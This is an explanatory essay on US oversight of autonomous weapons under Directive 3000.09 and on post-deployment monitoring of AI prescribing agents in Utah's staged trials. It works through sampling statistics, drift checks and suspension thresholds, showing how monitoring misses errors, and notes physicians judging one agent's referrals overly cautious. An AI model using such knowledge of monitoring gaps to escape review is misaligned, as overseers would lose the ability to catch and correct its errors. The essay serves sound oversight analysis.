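The Pentagon approves autonomous weapons that it orders and uses itself, whereas the FDA neither makes nor uses the insulin pumps it approves. The Pentagon's approval procedure is in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that dates from 2012. The latest public version is from 2023. Congress did not write the directive, so a defence secretary can change it without a congressional vote.

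### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities.

These exclusions do not closely match how dangerous the systems are. Software that spreads through an enemy's network and chooses which power stations to shut down could harm more civilians than a missile. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, as saying that other policies already govern cyber systems. Some naval mines compare a passing ship's sound and magnetic field with stored signatures before they explode, much as Harpy searches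 for radars. The directive also excludes a surveillance drone that finds a target, even when it sends the coordinates to an armed drone that the directive covers.

### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts once engineers have a preliminary design, so they can do early research without approval. Fielding means operational use, including sending a prototype into combat, so a unit can try out a weapon in an exercise before the second review.

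| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations of the controls, tactics and training have shown that they can |
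| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for the risk to anyone who is not a target | Tests match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes both less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves |
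| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished their review |

The first review also covers what happens if the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The weapon must then "terminate engagements or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive that input, so it must end the engagement. Its designers still need to decide whether it should fly home, crash or destroy itself, and each choice endangers different people.

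The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures for them. The three officials could therefore accept one drone that mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher once in 50 sightings and reject another with the same error rate. That may be reasonable if the first will search an empty desert and the second will search a suburb.

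Approval covers a particular weapon in a particular role. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again. The directive does not define "substantially", so people may disagree about when a weapon whose software changes every month needs new reviews.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Many weapons are exempt from review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode intended for autonomous use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire only at materiel (equipment, not people). A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The last exemption covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer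 that disables drones.

The reasoning behind the defensive exemptions is sound when the target is a missile, because nobody is on board and there is no time to ask for permission to fire. It is weaker when the target is an aircraft, which counts as equipment even if it has a crew. A new air defence system like the Patriot would probably qualify for an exemption, although Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still pass the Pentagon's ordinary testing and legal reviews, but less senior officials oversee them.

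The armed service that wants the weapon also has a large say in whether it is exempt. The service must document its reasons, and a working group of policy officials, lawyers, testers and other specialists can advise only when asked. A service in a hurry has an incentive to describe a borderline weapon as semi-autonomous, much as a British software company may have an incentive to classify its medical product as low-risk.

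Any of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a later review. A waiver covers only the senior reviews by the three officials. The weapon must still meet the requirements for realistic testing, legal review and appropriate human judgement, which are in other parts of the directive.

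### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Suppose the US Navy wants to buy a new gun like the Phalanx. The first step in the directive's flow chart is to check whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or whether it is only semi-autonomous. Neither is true, because the gun is new and selects its own targets. The next step is to check whether it is an operator-supervised weapon that defends people on a ship or base by attacking materiel. It is, so the Navy can follow the usual purchasing rules without a senior review.

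The gun would lose the exemption if the crew had no way to stop it. On an uncrewed ship, it would need a remote supervisor to qualify under the separate exemption for protecting such vessels. If the Navy wanted the gun to fire at swimmers approaching the hull, the three officials would have to review it, because swimmers are not materiel.

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto its target. A commander chooses the area and a model of tank, and the drone attacks the first match. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one because a model of tank is a type of target, not a specific target group. It is also lethal and offensive, so no exemption applies and it needs both reviews.

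At the first review, the officials would ask how the drone distinguishes a target tank from a similar one in an ally's army, and what it does if it finds no tank before its battery runs low. Before fielding, they would need to see test results against decoys and camouflage. If they approved the drone for tanks in open country, the Army would need a new approval before setting it to hunt lorries in a town, because both the targets and the surroundings would be substantially different.

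The Army could avoid the senior reviews by having the drone send a picture to an operator, who picks the particular tank. The hardware might be identical, and a software update could later remove the operator's step. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in this way without approval. Like an instructed limit on a language model, that rule depends on compliance unless engineers also lock the setting.

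### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and also requires yearly reviews. As of early December, neither an updated text nor an official statement that the Pentagon has issued one appears to be public, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, has changed. Both earlier versions were public, so a secret replacement would depart from past practice, although the memorandum does provide for a classified annex on other sensitive matters.

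The memorandum could support an update that loosens the rules or one that tightens them. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. But the memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop the senior reviews or the rule on human judgement. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected. Taken literally, this requirement would be stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can correct a drone that is out of contact.

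Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without official approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off its product during a battle. A company that discovers a fault and thinks the software is too dangerous to keep using would also need the government's agreement to disable it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that 90 days was too short to analyse the risks. He asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire, whether by the weapons themselves or because of targets recommended by software. He also warned that an enemy could cause an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the country where it happened would restrict American bases or flights.

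Yearly reviews are easier to defend than the deadline. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months, and more than ten years passed between the directive's first version and the 2023 one. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, said he was not especially worried about a new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to reject a drone that might attack them, but less direct reason to notice one that is slightly too willing to attack strangers.

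### Software that assigns targets

A typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. To use thousands of drones at once, armies want software that combines reports from many sensors, chooses targets and assigns a drone to each. CSIS proposes defining such software as an autonomous weapon system, so that the senior reviews would cover how targets are chosen. A review of the drones alone would examine only how accurately they reach their targets.

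The directive already deals with part of this problem, because its glossary defines an operator as a person. If software assigns the targets and no person selects them, the drones are not semi-autonomous. The drones and the software together would then appear to be an autonomous weapon system under the current definition.

The difficulty is that different offices may buy the two parts. One office could buy a drone that accepts coordinates and classify it as semi-autonomous, assuming a person will supply them. Another could buy planning software and treat it as outside the directive because it isn't a weapon. A third might connect the drone and the software years later. Under CSIS's definition, the second office would be responsible for asking what its software could eventually control.

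Just Security acknowledges that autonomy may come to lie in a network more than in any single weapon, but asks the Pentagon to clarify how its existing categories apply instead of replacing them. A broad definition would also add to the workload of senior reviewers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Many have nothing to do with targeting, but if even a quarter needed senior review, three busy officials would have to consider more than 90 systems, both before development and again before use.

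Neither position covers software that recommends targets for a person to approve, even if an officer accepts 200 recommendations in an hour. The Maven software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target would not have needed senior review under the current definition, and probably not under CSIS's either. A better test might be whether the people approving targets have enough time and information to reject a bad one. The Pentagon could then review the software and staffing together without deciding whether software is a weapon.

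### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Under Directive 3000.09, these reviews also cover semi-autonomous and exempt weapons, and they apply when the military modifies a weapon.

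The legal review of a rifle is fairly simple. Lawyers ask whether any treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a lawful target. The soldier then applies the law in each case. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's job, so the lawyers also have to ask how well it distinguishes tanks from tractors, and in which places and weather. They need the engineers' test results to answer this, because a description of the weapon isn't enough.

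Those results may stop being accurate when the software changes. The drone in the earlier example, which was hunting a rocket launcher, had about a one-in-three chance of at least one false match among 20 civilian vehicles. Suppose engineers retrain it to recognise a newer launcher, and the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The chance becomes:

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

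The drone looks the same with the new software, and its engineers may regard the new version as an improvement because it finds more launchers, but the lawyers who approved the old version have not assessed this one. A weapon that kept learning during use would be a worse problem, since it could change between attacks and leave no fixed version to review. A review can also become obsolete when the software stays the same but the surroundings change, for example if the enemy starts to move its launchers on civilian lorries.

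States could reduce the problem by defining in advance which changes require a new legal review, such as a new type of target or a drop in accuracy on a fixed set of tests. Article 36 does not require this. It also does not specify who should carry out the review or require states to publish it, and no international body checks the results. Only a minority of the Protocol's parties are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews.

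Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998 and is therefore bound by Article 36. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre review new weapons at several stages of a purchase. JSP 936 applies to military AI in general, including targeting software that the Pentagon's directive might leave out, and calls for more scrutiny as the risk rises. Britain has no equivalent of the American flow chart for referring certain autonomous weapons to three named officials.

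British policy also rules out some weapons in principle. In 2022 the ministry said it opposed systems that would identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Horowitz, by contrast, told the news site Breaking Defense in 2023 that the American directive prohibits no particular weapon. The practical difference may be small, because the British ministry accepts that setting a weapon's limits in advance can count as human involvement. A loitering munition with a tightly limited search area, for example, might be approved in both countries.

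### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to restrain anyone. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. The diplomats have a point, since requiring a person to approve every shot would make a ship's autonomous gun useless, but a rule loose enough for that gun would be reckless for a drone over a city.

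The FDA's rule for insulin controllers is similarly flexible, but the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, which show companies and doctors how it interprets the rule. The Pentagon has published no comparable record of its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons it has approved, whether it has ever refused one, or how often it has granted a waiver.

Officials have good reason to keep the details secret. If an enemy learned that a drone fails to recognise tanks covered in branches, it would cover its tanks in branches. This does not justify hiding the number of reviews, refusals and waivers, from which an enemy would learn almost nothing. Congress could also examine the details in private. The Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share safety test results with lawmakers, which would help even if the public never saw them.

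The waiver is defensible in a real emergency. If a new kind of drone is killing soldiers every day, more will die during the months spent waiting for signatures, and the Pentagon's second most senior civilian still makes the decision. But a temporary emergency can lead to a permanent exemption. If the waiver expired after six months unless the weapon passed the normal review, the military could still act quickly, with most of the risk removed.

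Both senior reviews must check that a weapon's use of AI is consistent with the Pentagon's principles and strategy for responsible AI. The three officials are unlikely to discover departures from these by reading a summary, so even a full review depends on work done at lower levels. GAO found in October 2026 that the office overseeing the strategy has problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledge some AI weapons and projects do not closely follow the guidelines.

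### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", and that Hegseth wants to combine buying weapons with using them and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command.

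*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more than they cost the United States. The published wording does not mention preventing unintended engagements.

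Funding is growing even faster than the organisation. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. Hegseth has also issued guidance meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of those weapons would probably be exempt from senior review anyway, because they defend people against uncrewed machines.

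There are good safety reasons to bring engineers and front-line units together. Soldiers notice faults that testers miss, and a fault is more dangerous the longer it takes to fix. The 2023 directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly. It applies to every part of the Pentagon, so the new command would have to follow it.

But if a unit rewrites its drones' software every week, someone must keep deciding whether a change is substantial enough to need a new senior review. If the command decides, it will be judging its own work under pressure to move fast. The Pentagon could give the decision to testers outside the command and agree with them beforehand on a list of changes that need no further approval. The list could include a new radio frequency but should not include a new type of target.

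## Monitoring, staged release and changes after deployment

An approval rests on tests of one version of an agent under particular conditions. After approval, developers update the software, different patients sign up, and enemies change their tactics. Regulators and armies therefore need to monitor agents in use and widen or withdraw the agents' authority based on what they find. Utah's prescribing trials are a good example because the state has published its agreements and some of the results.

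### Utah's three stages

In each trial, doctors start by approving every prescription before the software can issue it. They then check every prescription after it is issued, and finally check only a sample. The table combines terms published by the Utah Department of Commerce with the company's account of the acne trial in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

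| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions for acne |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two doctors each |
| Review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later sampling | 5 to 10 per cent a month | Random monthly sample | 10 per cent a month, plus every referral or side effect |
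| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98 per cent, then over 99 per cent | 95 per cent |

In the first stage of release, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have taken the drug, but a doctor will soon discover the mistake. In the third, most mistakes reach patients and no doctor looks for them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. Doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance, instead of 250 in total. Under the old rule, the software could have been cleared to renew blood thinners based on its results with vitamin D. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups match them, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups have advanced. The office also removed flecainide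 and butalbital from the list.

Nolla's task is harder in one respect, because no doctor has already chosen a drug for the patient. The software works from a questionnaire and a scan of the face from five angles. It may prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin tablets. Nolla announced the trial on 5 October 2026. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks, so doctors should still be reviewing every case in early December.

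To advance, Nolla must also have had no serious adverse events. By the rule of three, if none occur in 100 patients, the true rate could still be up to 3 per cent, and if none occur in 600, it could be up to 0.5 per cent. This is weak evidence that a potent drug is safe, but it may be enough for an acne cream.

### Doctronic's first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months of results, from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians judged. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other cases, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the request. At least one of the two accepted the recommendation in 97 per cent of cases.

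The 97 per cent figure favours the software because a second opinion could only raise its score. In a fairer test, a second physician would also review some of the recommendations that the first had accepted. Neither figure would meet Legion's threshold of 98 per cent, although Doctronic covers a wider range of drugs, about which doctors may disagree more.

The share of doubtful requests that the software held back is a more useful measure. Of every 1,000 requests, it recommended 720 and held back 280. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of its clinical referrals and considered the rest overly cautious. If that percentage applies to all 280, the software correctly held back about 193 requests. It also recommended about 65 that the first physician questioned, so it held back about 193 of 258 doubtful requests, or 75 per cent. If only the requests that both physicians questioned count as doubtful,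 it held back about 90 per cent.

An overall agreement rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose doctors would refuse 5 of every 1,000 requests. A program that approved everything would agree with them 99.5 per cent of the time and pass both of Legion's thresholds, but it would miss every dangerous request. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, objected in a June 2026 letter that agreement rates alone do not show that Doctronic's software is safe for independent use.

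About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the first stage, but physicians were still approving every renewal, so it provides little evidence of what would happen without their approval.

The state's answer to the medical board has the same limitation. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials declined to suspend the trial because a physician was reviewing every refill, but the board was largely concerned about patients who refill their drugs without such a review. Officials invited the board to examine the trial data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

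Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10 per cent of cases in its second stage, but the published agreement requires a check of every case. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it granted an extension.

### What a monthly sample can miss

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and 0.5 per cent of them are wrong, which is about 50 errors. If doctors check 200 decisions at random, the chance that they find no errors is:

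(1 − 0.005)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.37

The check would therefore find no errors in more than a third of months. The chance of it finding none for three months in a row is about 5 per cent, but about 150 errors would have occurred by then. The calculation also assumes that doctors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60 per cent, the chance of the check finding no errors in a given month rises to about 55 per cent.

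Checking 600 decisions would reduce the chance of finding no errors in a month to about 5 per cent. Doctronic's planned rate of 5 to 10 per cent would cover 500 to 1,000 of the 10,000, a reasonable number. But a percentage gives little protection when few people use the service. With 400 renewals a month, a 5 per cent sample is 20 cases, and the same error rate would go unnoticed in 90 per cent of months.

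Even a large sample misses most individual errors. Checking 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions would find about 5 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who find an error should therefore search the agent's records for similar cases. This is possible with Doctronic's system, which has to log every decision.

Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 10,000 prescription renewals, and half of them occur among 500 renewals for blood thinners and similar drugs. Checking 200 of those 500 would find about 10 errors, while checking 200 renewals at random would find about 1. Some checks still have to be random, because otherwise reviewers would miss errors involving drugs that everyone assumed were safe.

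### Drift and incident reports

Engineers use the word drift for changes that make an agent's original test results less relevant. For example, the patients may get older, doctors may adopt a new guideline, or the software may change. A monitor can look for drift by comparing the agent's current and past behaviour.

Suppose an agent normally approves 72 per cent of requests and receives 1,000 a month. The standard deviation of the monthly rate, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

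√(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

The standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. A common rule is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means an approval rate below about 68 per cent or above about 76 per cent. A rate of 80 per cent could mean that the agent had become careless, but the new patients might also be healthier. The rate could also stay steady while the agent approved more bad requests and refused more good ones.

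The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper therefore suggests repeating the tests a device passed before release and having independent clinicians review samples of its real work, as well as watching for drift. According to Innolitics, the agency also asks whether supervisory software could do some of this. Another useful signal in Utah's trials is how often pharmacists refer the software's renewals to a physician, because pharmacists don't work for the company.

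Incident reports can reveal harm that these methods miss, but only if someone connects the harm to the agent. Under its agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds after a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner will probably go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that software renewed the prescription. Few reports could mean that the software is safe or that nobody told the company about the harm. Contacting a random sample of patients a month after their renewals would help show which is true.

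US law requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days. It is unclear whether the FDA will apply this rule to prescribing agents. Executives at Doctronic, which is testing such an agent in Utah, regard their software as part of the state-regulated practice of medicine and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. The state's small AI office may therefore be the only regulator that routinely receives reports about the trial.

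### Deciding in advance when to suspend an agent

Utah officials can end the agreement with Doctronic at any time, but the agreement does not specify an error rate or type of injury that would require them to. Officials who have promoted a trial may find reasons to wait for another month of data, which is harder to do when a limit has been agreed in advance.

Any limit on errors has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose officials accept an error rate of 0.5 per cent and doctors check 1,000 decisions a month, so about 5 errors a month are normal. If officials suspend the agent whenever doctors find 10 or more errors in a month, chance alone will trigger a suspension in about 3 per cent of months. If the true error rate doubles to 1 per cent, the chance of a suspension is about 54 per cent in the first month and about 79 per cent within two months. A lower limit would catch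 a rise in errors sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

One death that the agent clearly caused should be enough to stop it from making similar decisions, since a pattern would only appear after more deaths. Officials could suspend its decisions about the affected group of drugs and let the rest continue.

Suspension can also harm patients, especially those who need a blood thinner and have no doctor. Sending the agent back to the first stage, where a physician approves each renewal, would usually be better than switching it off, but the company must have enough physicians available. If an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month and each review takes three minutes, the company would need 500 hours of physicians' time a month.

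### Change control plans

The FDA ordinarily expects a manufacturer to seek a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. For software that improves every few months, this would mean frequent applications. A change control plan lets the FDA approve some changes beforehand. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes, describes how it will test each one and assesses the risks. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress authorised them.

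For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might want to support a new camera. Its plan could require the program to detect at least as much disease in the new camera's images as in the old one's. If the program passes, the maker can release the update without asking the FDA again; otherwise, the maker has to keep the old version or submit a new application. The plan would not let the maker extend the program to a different disease, because the FDA has not assessed the program for that purpose.

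Small adjustments can matter as much as new features. After physicians judged many of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. This might spare some patients a needless referral, but it could let through more requests that a doctor should review. Results from the more cautious version would no longer show how often the software makes that mistake.

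In its proposal to the state, Doctronic also promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the software's training. The version doctors sample in the third stage could therefore differ from the one they approved in the first. The agreement does not list which changes would require the software to return to an earlier stage, but a change control plan could list them.

### When an outside company updates the model

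Many medical agents run on a language model that belongs to another company. If that company changes the model, the agent may behave differently even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. In its paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to such updates.

A contract can require the model's developer to give notice of updates and keep the old version available for a time. The FDA also suggests that developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could then refer to this information in their own applications. A manufacturer can avoid surprise updates by running a copy of the model on its own computers, but it is then responsible for fixing the model's faults.

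Contracts do not reveal unannounced changes, so in 2024 Innolitics proposed that manufacturers repeat a fixed test every night. The test has to be large. Suppose an update raises the rate at which an agent misses danger signs from 1 to 2 per cent. In a test of 200 conversations, the expected number of misses rises from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance. In a test of 2,000, it rises from 20 to 40, which is unlikely to be chance.

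If the manufacturer has notice of an update, it can run the new model alongside the old one without letting the new one act. Doctors then need to examine only the cases in which the two disagree, or 300 cases if they differ on 3 per cent of 10,000 requests. This method can miss errors that both models make, but those errors predate the update.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

In its August paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about devices that use generative AI if manufacturers monitor them more closely after release. This would trade some of the evidence gathered before release for evidence gathered during use.

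Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports the idea. It argues that a pre-release study covers only one version of the software and one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a small company before it has anything to sell. Monitoring continues as the software and the patients change, and can detect failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier clearance, but these are real weaknesses of testing before release.

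The main objection is that monitoring usually discovers errors after they have affected patients. The number of errors before anyone acts is roughly:

error rate × decisions per month × months until detection

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a three-month delay in detecting the problem means 150 errors. At 1,000 decisions a month, the same delay means 15. A slow release is therefore much safer, provided that doctors check enough cases to detect the problem just as quickly.

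A company also has less reason to look for faults once its product is earning money, and regulators find it harder to withdraw a product that patients rely on. The FDA has had this problem with drugs. Since 1992 it has approved some treatments for serious diseases on early evidence, provided their makers complete further trials. Many of those trials ran late, and in 2022 Congress gave the agency more power to insist on them.

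Accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards makes the most sense when harm appears quickly and doctors can reverse it, as with an acne cream. It makes much less sense for an agent that orders clot-dissolving drugs for strokes, because doctors may be unable to tell whether the drug or the stroke caused a fatal bleed. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for evidence about very rare errors, since it needs as many cases to find them as a test before release would.

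### Retesting weapons in service

Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense also requires its central testing office to set standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons in service. The armed forces must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests. A substantial change can also require a new senior review. The testing office may struggle to enforce its standards after the staff cuts ordered in 2025.

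After a weapon's software changes, testers must repeat earlier tests to check that its safety features still work, and look for new operating states. Suppose a drone can travel, search, attack or return. These four states allow 12 switches from one to another. If an update also lets the drone land beside a road and wait for a target, there are five states and 20 switches. Testers have to check how the drone behaves in the waiting state and during the new switches, including whether it returns properly if its operator cancels the attack while it is on the ground.

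This approach works less well for a neural network that recognises targets. Retraining can change which vehicles the network mistakes for a launcher, even if it adds no new states. Testers can detect such changes only by repeating the recognition tests with a wide range of vehicles.

The FDA's change control plans allow specified updates without further approval, but the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has no clear equivalent. The directive's principles call for the ability to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but the public text does not specify how many mistaken strikes would require commanders to deactivate it.

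### Why armies learn less from mistakes

An army could widen a weapon's authority in stages, much as Utah does. Software might first suggest targets while operators decide whether to attack. Once its suggestions had matched their choices often enough, it might attack under supervision. But if the software mistakes a bus for a tank, an operator who sees only the drone's picture may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be counted as a success.

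A decision is usually easier to check in Utah's prescription renewals than after a military strike. A reviewer who doubts a renewal can usually phone the patient or look at a medical record. After a strike, the target may be behind enemy lines, and the weapon that recorded the target may have destroyed itself. The people who know who was in a targeted vehicle may be dead or have reasons to lie. Published death tolls for the school strike at Minab differ, even though journalists and UN investigators examined it.

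Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and later confirms what 40 of them hit. Two of those 40 hit the wrong target, an error rate of 5 per cent. The other 60 could all have been right or all wrong, so the true rate for all 100 strikes could be anywhere from 2 to 62 per cent. The known cases are also not a random sample, because investigators can reach some places much more easily than others.

Armies can discover mistakes involving allies much more easily than mistakes involving civilians in territory they cannot reach. Britain knew quickly that one of its Tornados was missing in 2003, and the inquiry had access to the Patriot crew. If the same battery had hit a civilian vehicle in inaccessible territory, the strike might have been recorded as a successful engagement. Armies also rarely learn which legitimate targets a weapon passed over, so they cannot easily measure those errors either.

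Weapons can help investigators by sending back images before impact and recording why they selected a target, as the Senate's draft defence bill would require. Jamming may block the images, and a record of what the software detected does not show whether the detection was correct, so investigators still need independent evidence, such as satellite pictures, interviews or site visits. If an army cannot obtain such evidence, a long run of apparently successful strikes is a poor reason to give the weapon a larger search area or let it attack more kinds of target.
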